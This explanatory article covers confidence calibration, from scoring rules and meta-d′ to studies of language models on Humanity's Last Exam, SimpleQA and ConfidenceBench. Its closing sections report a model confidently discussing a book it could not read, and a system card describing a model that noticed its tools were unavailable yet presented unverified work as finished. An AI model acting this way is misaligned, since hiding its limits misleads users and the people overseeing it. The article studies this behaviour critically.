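Let $u(a,\theta)$ be the mark for answer $a$ when the truth is $\theta$, and let $X(a,\theta)$ be the quantity whose expected value the student has to report. For a question about confidence, $X$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Pęski and Stewart prove that the question is incentivizable if

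$$X(a,\theta) = \gamma(a)\left[u(a,\theta) + d(\theta)\right] + \kappa(a)$$

where $\gamma(a)$ is not zero. In words, the student may report the mark she expects, plus anything that her choice can't affect. The scale and starting point can differ from one answer to another. On an ordinary multiple-choice question worth one mark, $X$ and $u$ are the same, so the examiner can reward confidence safely.

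The payment they use is a lottery that economists call the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. The examiner draws a random number $z$ between 0 and 1. If the stated confidence $p$ is at least $z$, the student wins a prize if her answer is right. Otherwise, she wins the prize with probability $z$. Her overall chance of winning is

$$pq + \frac{1-p^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + q^2 - (p-q)^2\right]$$

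Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives the expected repaired score, so the two schemes create the same incentives. The student in the table has a 68% chance of the prize if she gives the most likely answer and a 50% chance if she gives a false one. Like the single prize in the experiments by Danz and colleagues, this lottery works even for students who dislike risk.

Many experiments reward confidence in a way that fails this test. Pęski and Stewart give the example of Niederle and Vesterlund's 2007 study of competition, which paid participants a bonus for correctly guessing their rank in a group of four. A participant who was unlikely to come first could do badly on purpose, guess last place and collect the bonus.

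#### Partial credit and pass marks

Partial credit can make it impossible to reward confidence without sometimes pushing students away from their best answer. Suppose the answer is a number from 1 to 5, with one mark for the exact number and half a mark for being one away. A student gives 1 a 45% chance, 3 a 35% chance and 4 a 20% chance. Answering 1 earns an expected 0.45 marks, and so does answering 3, because $0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.45$. A reward that grows with the chance of being exactly right favours 1, and would still favour it if 3 had a very slightly higher expected mark.

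Pęski and Stewart show that no other way of rewarding confidence can fix this when there are at least four possible answers. Whenever two answers are equally good and better than all the others, the reward for confidence must not favor either one, which tightly limits what the examiner can ask. She can avoid the problem by asking how many marks the student expects the answer to earn, which is 0.45 for both.

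On a whole exam, too, an examiner can safely reward students for reporting the score they expect, but not for reporting their chance of reaching a fixed score, such as a pass mark. Suppose an exam asks the same four-option question four times. A student who is 40% sure of one option should write it every time, for an expected score of 1.6. If the examiner also rewards her confidence that she will get at least one right, she may prefer to write each option once, which guarantees her exactly one mark.

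These difficulties don't arise if students give a probability for every option, as they do in decision analysis courses, because their probabilities then don't depend on which answer they choose. Asking for a single number saves students time but requires more care from the examiner.

Under a safe scheme, the examiner can also truthfully give people the simple instruction to choose the answer they think best and then say how sure they are. In experiments by Danz and colleagues, participants who heard only that honesty was best made the fewest false reports. Pęski and Stewart point out that an examiner can honestly tell people to treat the two tasks separately only if the question is incentivizable.

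### Comparing people who know different amounts

Even a good measure of discrimination can be unfair to people who know less. Someone with strong evidence for most answers will easily notice the few they are unsure of, which is harder for someone whose evidence is weak for every answer. In 2012 the psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a measure called meta-d′ ("meta d prime"), which compares a person's discrimination with the level their accuracy predicts.

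It comes from signal detection theory, a model of how people make decisions from noisy evidence. Suppose each question has two options, and the person's evidence is a single number $e$. This number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on $+d'/2$ when the first option is right and on $-d'/2$ when the second is. The person chooses the first option if $e$ is positive and the second if it is negative, and feels more confident the farther $e$ is from zero. The distance $d'$ between the two centres determines accuracy, which is $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A $d'$ of 1 means 69% of answers are right, and a $d'$ of 2 means 84%.

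The model also predicts how confidence should behave. If the person says "sure" whenever $e$ is more than $c$ away from zero, then

$$\text{share of right answers marked sure} = \frac{\Phi(d'/2 - c)}{\Phi(d'/2)}$$
$$\text{share of wrong answers marked sure} = \frac{\Phi(-d'/2 - c)}{\Phi(-d'/2)}$$

Meta-d′ is the value of $d'$ that would produce the confidences the person gave. Dividing it by their real $d'$ shows how much of the evidence behind their answers they also used to set their confidence.

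| Person | Share right | d′ | Right answers marked sure | Wrong answers marked sure | Meta-d′ | Meta-d′ divided by d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 84% | 2 | 59% | 14% | 2 | 1 |
| F | 84% | 2 | 59% | 36% | 1 | 0.5 |
| G | 69% | 1 | 59% | 36% | 1 | 1 |

F and G are equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Under the model, this is the best that someone who gets 69% right, like G, can do, but F should be able to do much better.

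A simpler and more common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for someone with no discrimination and 1 for someone with perfect discrimination. It doesn't correct for accuracy, so E scores 0.73 and G only 0.62, although both use all the evidence they have.

The correction relies on a model that exams often don't fit. A student who knows 50 of 100 true/false answers, guesses the rest and marks only the known ones as sure will get about 75 right, and none of his 25 or so wrong answers will be marked sure. Under the model, someone with 75% accuracy who is sure of two thirds of their right answers should also be sure of about 9 wrong ones. The student therefore seems to have more insight than is possible, because the questions weren't equally hard for him and he could tell the easy ones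 from the hard ones. Meta-d′ is better suited to experiments in which people make the same kind of judgement hundreds of times, such as which of two patches is brighter, than to exams that mix easy and hard facts.

Meta-d′ also does not measure calibration. If F wrote 99% for "sure" and 90% for "unsure", the result would be the same as with 80% and 60%. The model cannot estimate meta-d′ for someone like A or C, who writes the same number every time. If accuracy is close to chance, $d'$ is close to zero, so dividing by it gives unstable results.

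These problems are worse on short exams. On 100 questions, E would be sure of about two wrong answers and F of about six, and those three or four extra answers account for the whole difference between a ratio of 1 and a ratio of 0.5. On a 20-question test like the one in Örebro, a single answer would usually account for it.

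## Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA with a confidence question added

*Humanity's Last Exam* and SimpleQA are large sets of exam questions that test what language models know. Researchers also ask the models how confident they are in their answers, and usually summarise the results in a single calibration error. This error depends heavily on how many answers are right, so it can fall when a model learns more facts, even if the model gets no better at judging what it knows.

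### Three ways to get a confidence from a model

The simplest way is to ask the model to write a percentage beside its answer, as a student would.

Another way to measure a model's confidence uses the probabilities it assigns to every possible next piece of text as it writes. An examiner can show the model a question and one of its own earlier answers, ask whether that answer is true or false, and read off the probability it assigns to "True".

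An examiner can also ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. If it gives one answer in 35 of 50 replies, its confidence in that answer is 70%. This works only if the model generates its replies with some randomness and someone groups answers that mean the same thing in different words.

These methods can disagree. A model might give the same wrong answer 50 times out of 50 and write 60% beside it each time.

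### P(True) and P(IK)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On multiple-choice questions, they measured a model's confidence in each option by the probability it assigned to that option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated when they were shown all the options before answering, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" made them less accurate and worse calibrated.

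Kadavath and colleagues then introduced two measures. One, P(True), is the probability of "True" described above. Without worked examples, it was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general. Showing the model several of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped on short-answer questions.

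P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it answers a question, of the probability that it will answer correctly. The researchers had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict the share it got right through an extra output. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was 67%. They then tested the trained model on other tasks. Discrimination in the table is the chance that P(IK) is higher for a question the model usually gets right than for one it usually gets wrong.

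| Task | Discrimination, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | Discrimination, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Word problems in mathematics (never trained on) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

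After training on trivia alone, the model sorted arithmetic questions better than trivia questions, but its Brier score was worse on arithmetic because its confidences there were poorly calibrated. On story completion, P(IK) was low for almost every item, and the Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score for always writing 50%.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects a model's self-knowledge or only how hard a question is for any model. They compared two models that were about equally capable but had been trained on different text. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own right answers than each other's, so P(IK) seems to contain some information about the particular model, though perhaps not much.

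Later researchers had to work with different models, because companies now commonly train their models further on people's ratings of replies. Kadavath and colleagues found that this training made the models' probabilities too extreme, but that flattening all the probabilities in the same way largely fixed the problem. With their setting, a 99% probability between two options becomes 86%. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that flattening can't fix.

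Companies also often hide the probabilities, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. Examiners then have to ask for a written percentage or count how often the model repeats an answer. Kadavath and colleagues had tried training a model to write its own percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and went back to the extra output.

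### The confidence question in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 experts. About a quarter are multiple-choice with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The model is told to write out its reasoning, then give a final answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Another model, o3-mini, marks the answers.

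Phan and colleagues use a slightly different calibration error from the one in the first section. Their root-mean-square calibration error is the square root of the calibration term in Murphy's decomposition, with $P_k$ now standing for the average confidence in group $k$:

$$E = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - \bar{o}_k)^2}$$

$E$ does not measure discrimination, and it gives large gaps more weight because the gaps are squared. If confidence is 10 points too high on half the answers and 90 points too high on the other half, the average gap is 50 points but $E$ is 64.

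| Model | Share right | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | 87 | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | 82 | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73 | 82% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 80 | 93% |

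The last column is the sum of the two before it and sets an upper limit on average confidence, because $E$ is never smaller than the average gap. Except for DeepSeek-R1's, the results look much like those of a model that writes about 90% beside every answer.

### Why a smarter model looks better calibrated

Suppose a model writes 90% beside every answer and gets 10% of them right. Its calibration error is 80 points. If its successor also writes 90% every time but gets 60% right, the error is only 30 points. The successor is much more accurate, but its confidences are just as useless for finding the mistakes, because they are the same for every answer.

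Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four models on five sets of questions and also found larger calibration errors on the sets where the models got fewer answers right. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −1 for a Gemini model, nearly as strong for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that adjusted its confidence properly would show almost no correlation, though each of these correlations is based on only five sets. When different models take the same exam, the most accurate isn't always the best calibrated, as *ConfidenceBench* (2026) showed in a test of 15 models.

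Have newer models improved by more than their higher accuracy explains? Wang and colleagues tested five models from 2026 on *Humanity's Last Exam* and published their average gaps rather than $E$. An older model's average gap can't be larger than its $E$, and because no gap exceeds 100 points, it can't be smaller than $E^2$ (with $E$ as a fraction). GPT-4o's average gap was therefore between 79 and 89 points.

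| Older and newer model | Share right | Average gap in points | Rise in accuracy | Fall in average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 | 2.7% → 10.1% | 79–89 → 68 | 7.4 | 11 to 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.1% → 20.5% | 71–84 → 46 | 16.4 | 25 to 38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4.6% → 15.1% | 77–88 → 79 | 10.5 | −2 to 9 |
| Grok 2, Grok 4.20 | 3.0% → 6.9% | 76–87 → 73 | 3.9 | 3 to 14 |

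If an overconfident model's average confidence stays the same, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy falls by as much as accuracy rises. The gap fell by more than accuracy rose for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and by less for the Google ones, while the figures for xAI's Grok are consistent with either. The fifth model, Mistral Large, got 5.3% right with a gap of 81 points.

These comparisons are rough. Flash-Lite is a smaller kind of model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Wang and colleagues ran Grok 4.20 without its reasoning mode. They averaged each model's stated confidence over 50 replies and counted a reply without a readable percentage as 100%. They had usable results from Claude on only 1,486 questions, compared with more than 2,000 for the others.

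Even the larger improvements mean only that average confidence came down, which doesn't demonstrate more self-knowledge. A model that wrote 66% beside every answer and got 20.5% right would match Claude Opus 4.6's figures without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer could get the same result by subtracting 25 points from every confidence an older model gave. To show whether a newer model is better at making that distinction, researchers would also have to publish a measure of discrimination, as Kadavath and colleagues did.

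### Questions chosen because models failed them

Before experts reviewed a question for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers tried it on several leading models. They rejected it if the models could answer it or, for multiple choice, if the models did better on average than random guessing. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to expert review.

This selection makes the models that took part in it look much more overconfident than they are. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If the examiners keep only the 200 it missed and it gives the same replies again, it will get none right at 80% confidence, a calibration error of 80 points. Any reasonable confidence above zero would have made it look overconfident. Quiz writers who liked surprising facts made people look more overconfident too, though to a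 lesser degree.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy is partly by design. The models used to pick the questions later got a few of them right because their replies vary from one attempt to the next. The selection affects newer models less, though they may share some of the older models' misconceptions. Some of the fall in calibration error since 2025 is therefore likely to come from testing models that the organisers hadn't used to pick the questions.

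Mistakes in the answer key also make models look overconfident. If 10% of the official answers were wrong, a model that gave the true answer to every question with 100% confidence would have an average gap of 10 points between its confidence and its measured accuracy. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised faulty questions and tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and six other models on the original and revised versions to show how much the corrections matter.

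Phan and colleagues treat high calibration error as a sign that a model hallucinates, or makes things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model can do either without the other. A model that invents every answer and writes 0% beside each has a calibration error of 0, while one that is always right and writes 0% has an error of 100 points. The Brier score shares the first problem, since it can reward deliberately wrong answers. It would often be better to withhold such answers, and some exams encourage this by announcing a penalty for mistakes.

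### Stated confidence and repeated answers on SimpleQA

OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,300 short factual questions, in 2024. It asked models to state their confidence as a percentage and also checked how often a model repeated the same answer. Phan and colleagues later adopted OpenAI's way of asking for the percentage. In 2025 Google released a smaller, corrected set called SimpleQA Verified, but Wang and colleagues tested with the original.

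The same five models took both exams, so we can see how much their confidence changed on easier questions. We calculated each model's average confidence below by adding its accuracy to the average gap between its confidence and accuracy. The result is correct if the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, and too high otherwise.

| Model | Share right, Humanity's Last Exam | Average confidence | Share right, SimpleQA | Average confidence |
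|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 78% | 34% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 66% | 48% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15% | 94% | 61% | 99% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7% | 80% | 23% | 84% |
| Mistral Large | 5% | 87% | 26% | 86% |

Accuracy was 16 to 46 points higher on SimpleQA than on Humanity's Last Exam, but average confidence was at most 7 points higher. This is a much stronger hard-easy effect than in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's quizzes, where people's confidence varied almost half as much as their accuracy. Gemini's calibration error fell from 79 points to 38 because it answered more questions correctly, even though it reported near-certainty in all its answers on both exams.

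To measure agreement, Wang and colleagues asked each question 50 times and had GPT-5.4 group the answers by meaning. They used 25 replies to pick the most common answer and the other 25 to count how often it came up. Using the largest group's share of all the replies as the confidence would give too high a figure when several answers are about equally common. For example, if a model is equally likely to give either of two answers and replies ten times, the more common one will make up 62% of the replies on average, by chance.

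| Model | Humanity's Last Exam: error of stated confidence | Error of answer frequency | SimpleQA: error of stated confidence | Error of answer frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | 45 | 52 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | 44 | 20 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 79 | 52 | 38 | 17 |
| Grok 4.20 | 73 | 58 | 61 | 35 |
| Mistral Large | 81 | 67 | 60 | 51 |

Answer frequency was better calibrated than the written percentages in nine of these ten cases. The exception was Claude on SimpleQA. It got 48% right, but its most common answer made up 84% of its replies on average, so it often repeated the same mistake. Its written percentages were lower and closer to its actual accuracy.

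Repeating a question reveals only the mistakes that a model doesn't make every time. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reports that hallucination detectors flagged replies that already admitted uncertainty more often than they flagged confident errors. When a model made the same error however the question was worded, signals from inside the model were more informative than anything in its replies.

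Rewording can still help when the probabilities are available. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested small open models on facts with a fixed list of possible answers. The probability of the chosen answer was usually too high. They got better results by wording each fact five ways and averaging the answer's probability, counting it as zero whenever the model preferred another answer. An answer that gets 90% in three wordings and loses in the other two would have a confidence of 54%. The method reduced the calibration error of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 19 points to 5.

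### Does more reasoning help?

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. The models often stated confidences above 85% for wrong answers, even though they work through a problem in writing before they answer.

Mei and colleagues let two of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, reason for longer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. If both figures are percentage points, the models also became more confident, because the error would have fallen about twice as much had their confidence stayed the same. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose much more. Longer reasoning is more likely to solve a science problem than to recover a date the model never learned, and it seems to have made the models surer of their wrong answers.

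Asking for criticism worked better. In one example, a model had to give the year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a piece from Richard Serra. It answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the right answer was 1969. The researchers then gave its reasoning to a model in a new session and asked it to identify the flaws. It replied that the answer rested on guesses from the artists' biographies and lowered the confidence to 20%.

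This kind of review improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worse. The benefit was largest on SimpleQA, the hardest set for these models. On the easier StrategyQA, the strictest form of review slightly increased the average error. Asking a model to find flaws may work partly by lowering its confidence in every answer, as training may do in people.

### People and models on the same questions

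Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared people with models directly in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions by combining facts from Wikidata, a public database, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the questions before. Each person answered ten questions from a subset of 2,000.

| Test taker | Share right | Average confidence |
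|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% |
| o1 | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 63% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 61% | 94% |

People were about as accurate as GPT-4o but far less overconfident, mainly because they were willing to admit they didn't know. They gave about 35% of their answers a confidence of 50%, and 54% of those were right. When they were certain, they were right 81% of the time, almost exactly as often as in the general-knowledge quizzes of the 1970s.

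The models used only a narrow part of the scale, but their confidences still contained some information. Sun and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time when it stated 100% and only about 54% of the time when it stated 90%. They see this as a serious weakness because the model's overconfidence grows as it becomes less sure. A reader who knew the pattern could also treat 90% as a strong warning, but would still miss many mistakes, since confidence explained only 7% of the variation in whether GPT-4o's answers were right.

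In a second experiment, people answered a question, saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own. This raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but it raised their confidence more. Their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw its stated confidence. Seeing the stated confidence didn't significantly improve their accuracy. When the model's confidence was between 80% and 90%, people became more confident even though its answers didn't improve their accuracy.

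## ConfidenceBench and questions the test taker cannot know

*Humanity's Last Exam* uses questions chosen because models had failed them, so almost any confidence made the models look overconfident. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an exam that mixes questions most models can answer with questions nobody should be able to answer. The exam, ConfidenceBench, was published in July 2026 and has 200 four-option questions, including 50 of each kind.

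| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | Someone puts a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table. Where is the marble? |
| Exact arithmetic | Take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456 and round to a whole number. |
| Word lookup | Which word comes fifth in the seventh chapter of the second Harry Potter novel? |
| Unknowable | What colour was the kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026? |

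ffrench-Constant wrote all the questions without AI help and keeps them private, so that they don't end up in training data. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the exam three times each. The prompt asked for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 100 means certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. It didn't mention how the answers would be scored.

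### The baseline and the refusals

Someone who guesses at random and honestly writes 25% has an expected Brier score of

$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$$

ffrench-Constant and colleagues use this as their baseline. They also use it for refusals. If a model declines to answer, or its reply contains no readable choice, they pick an option at random and record a confidence of 25%. Leaving refusals out would flatter models that refuse the hardest questions.

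This rule can give a refusal a better score than an honest but unsure answer. A model with a chance $p$ of being right expects a score of $p(1-p)$ if it answers and reports $p$. Lower scores are better, so answering is worse than refusing, which scores 0.1875, whenever $p$ is between 25% and 75%. A model that is 60% sure, for example, expects 0.24 from answering. The Brier score also rewards a knowingly wrong answer, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when $p$ is. Models that hadn't been told about the scoring had no incentive to exploit this. Most refusals came on the word lookup questions, usually because a model declined to reproduce text from a copyrighted book, not because it was unsure.

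Refusals could still affect the results. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, and the results table lists only its other 488 replies, so it isn't clear whether its published accuracy of 70.5% includes the refusals. If it doesn't, counting a quarter of the refusals as right would lower the accuracy to 62%.

### Is the most accurate model the best calibrated?

The table shows eight of the models and one human volunteer. The fourth column gives the Brier score each would have got by giving their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer, as A did in the first section.

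| Test taker | Share right | Brier score | Brier score with one uniform, accurate confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.078 |
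| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Five of the fifteen models scored worse than the baseline of 0.1875. Even a perfectly calibrated model can do this if it gets 67% of the questions right and gives 67% confidence for every answer. Claude Opus 4.1 was right 67.3% of the time and scored 0.191, which is worse than the baseline but better than the 0.220 it would have scored by giving 67.3% for every answer. Flash-Lite did do badly, since its confidences made its score much worse than giving 55% for every answer would have.

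ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, which they say is Claude Opus 4.6. The Brier scores don't support this. The two models tie to three decimals, and their scores typically varied by 0.012 and 0.006 from one run to the next. The Brier score also mixes calibration with accuracy and discrimination, so even a clear difference wouldn't have settled which model was better calibrated.

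Calibration error is the more relevant measure, and GPT-5 Standard's is very slightly lower than Claude's. Gemini's is a little higher than Claude's, but the difference is smaller than the variation between Gemini's runs. A smoothed version of calibration error, which doesn't depend on how the researchers group the confidences, shows a clearer difference, with 0.059 for Claude and 0.115 for Gemini.

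The fourth column also shows that Claude's confidences were more useful. They improved its score by 0.079 compared with a uniform confidence, while Gemini's improved its score by 0.040. Gemini made fewer mistakes and so had less to gain, but its improvement was also proportionally smaller, at 28% against Claude's 44%.

Comparing two models of equal accuracy gives better evidence that accuracy and calibration are different things. In *Confidence Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got about 69% right and refused almost nothing, yet Gemini's calibration error was twice as large. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found a similar difference when five models predicted the outcomes of 300 events from a prediction market. The models got between 64% and 69% right, but the largest calibration error was about three times the smallest.

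Still, more accurate models are usually better calibrated. Across the fifteen models in ConfidenceBench, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error is about −0.8, so a buyer could guess fairly well from accuracy alone which models were badly calibrated.

The evidence on reasoning effort is weaker. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard setting, then got slightly worse at the high setting. Its calibration error barely changed, so most of the improvement probably came from GPT-5 getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that more reasoning broadly goes with better calibration, but on the prediction market questions, the version of GPT-5.2 that reasoned the longest was worse calibrated.

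### How models guess the unknowable

Nearly all the models did well on arithmetic and gave correspondingly high confidences. Flash-Lite was the exception, and it was also severely overconfident on the spatial and word lookup questions. On the unknowable questions, models tended to give a confidence of 25% but were right much more often than that.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's total gives an idea of how much more often. A model that got every unknowable question wrong and everything else right would score 75%. Gemini scored 82.7%, so it must have been right on at least 31% of the unknowable questions. If it got 90% of the others right, it was right on 61% of the unknowable ones. Luck could explain 31% but hardly 61%, because a random guesser's score on 50 questions typically varies by about 6 points.

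Keeping the questions private prevents models from memorising the answers, but it doesn't remove clues to them. If most kiosks in a city are green, anyone who knows the city has a better than 25% chance of picking the right colour. The question writer also has to invent three wrong options, which may sound slightly less natural than the true one.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such clues can help a model. Four leading models answered questions about images without seeing the images, and kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. That model had learned the question writers' habits from a large public set of examples, which nobody can do with ConfidenceBench,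 so gains there should be smaller.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 46% of image questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. At least one of five independent random guessers would be right on 76% of four-option questions, so the 46% figure is not impressive by itself. The paper's comparison across subjects is more informative. Seeing the image raised accuracy by 77 percentage points in one subject and by only 1 point in another.

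If a model writes 25% beside its guesses, its score gets worse as more of them turn out to be right. The penalty at 25% is 0.0625 for a wrong answer and 0.5625 for a right one, so the average penalty is 0.1875 for a model that gets 25% of these questions right and 0.2625 for one that gets 40% right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the unknowable questions the main source of miscalibration, but writing 25% beside better guesses is a fairly harmless mistake, because a reader who sees 25% will check the answer, as they should. The 25% may not even be the model's own estimate, since the prompt gives it as the number to write for a random guess.

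A question like the one about the kiosk is also easy to recognise as unanswerable. Even Flash-Lite, which was close to certain of nearly everything on *Humanity's Last Exam*, was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. Questions about a word in a novel are harder to judge, because models were trained on many novels and have to work out whether they remember the particular page. Flash-Lite's severe overconfidence on those questions suggests that it can recognise a type of question nobody could answer, but can't tell which ordinary facts it is missing.

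### What one volunteer can show

The volunteer answered all 200 questions in one session, with internet access and exactly one minute for each. Their Brier score of 0.105 ranked third, behind two models, and their calibration error was the lowest of any test taker.

The published accuracy figures are inconsistent. The volunteer got 88% right on arithmetic, 92% on spatial reasoning, 56% on word lookup and 28% on the unknowable questions. With 50 questions of each kind, that is 132 right answers, or 66%, but the reported accuracy for the whole exam is 70.5%.

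The volunteer's result shows that a person can match the best models on this exam, but it doesn't show how well people usually do. B from the first section also scored 0.105, and over many 200-question exams, B's score would typically vary by about 0.017 either way by chance. The difference of 0.002 between the volunteer and the top models is therefore too small to distinguish from chance. Internet access also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because someone who finds a word online can be confident about it without being good at judging their own memory.

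The volunteer's score of 28% on the unknowable questions was close to random guessing. Either the clues that helped the models are hard for a person to use in a minute, or this person didn't look for them. Testing several volunteers on only the unknowable questions could show which explanation is right.

Scores on an earlier, 100-question version of the exam could range from −10,000 (every answer wrong with full confidence) to 1,000 (every answer right with full confidence). The leaderboard on the website *Confidence Bench* lists a human tester at 397 points and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at −574. Newer models have clearly closed much of that gap, but the scoring has changed, so comparing results from the two versions can't show by how much.

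### A book that the models could not read

The Doctor Fry test, also from 2026, did not ask for a numerical confidence. The tester, a colleague of Fryxell's, bought a second-hand copy of *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of a headmaster. The publisher had printed only 2,000 copies, and the tester found no sign that anyone had digitised the text. The tester told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that they had just read the chapter on Fry's time teaching at Durham, and asked what the model made of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities.

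The model replied that the description seemed "slightly generous". It had found online that Fry played for his school's cricket team in 1869 and 1870, and it attributed the supposed exaggeration to Winterbottom's admiration for Fry. The tester, who had the book, said almost none of this matched what Winterbottom wrote. The model gave similar answers at every level of reasoning and never said that it couldn't read the book.

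The tester then repeated the question and asked for epistemic humility and no unsubstantiated claims. Only the version with low reasoning effort answered that it had no access to the text. The others made much the same claims as before but labeled them "cautious" or "tentative".

The tester asked one question about one book and has not published the passage, so that it can be reused on future models. The question also assumed that the model could discuss the description, and ConfidenceBench's prompt does not assume this. Asadi and colleagues found something similar with missing images. When they asked about an image without saying it was missing, leading models described it with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When they told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it became more cautious and got fewer answers right.

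### Not knowing, or not saying

GPT-5.6 Sol may have been unable to detect that it lacked the book. Or it may have been able to detect this but not reported it, perhaps because its training rewarded confident answers. Both possibilities would produce the same reply, but several kinds of evidence could help distinguish them.

If a model notes in the reasoning before its answer that it can't find the text, and then discusses the description anyway, it has failed to report a limit it had recognised. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes some tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol recognised in its reasoning that its tools were unavailable, and sometimes planned to disclose this, but then presented unverified work as finished. OpenAI also tracks "concealed uncertainty" in simulated ChatGPT conversations, and predicted about 10% less of it from this model than from GPT-5.5. So the same model does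 sometimes leave out limits it has noticed, though this doesn't prove that it did so with *Doctor Fry*.

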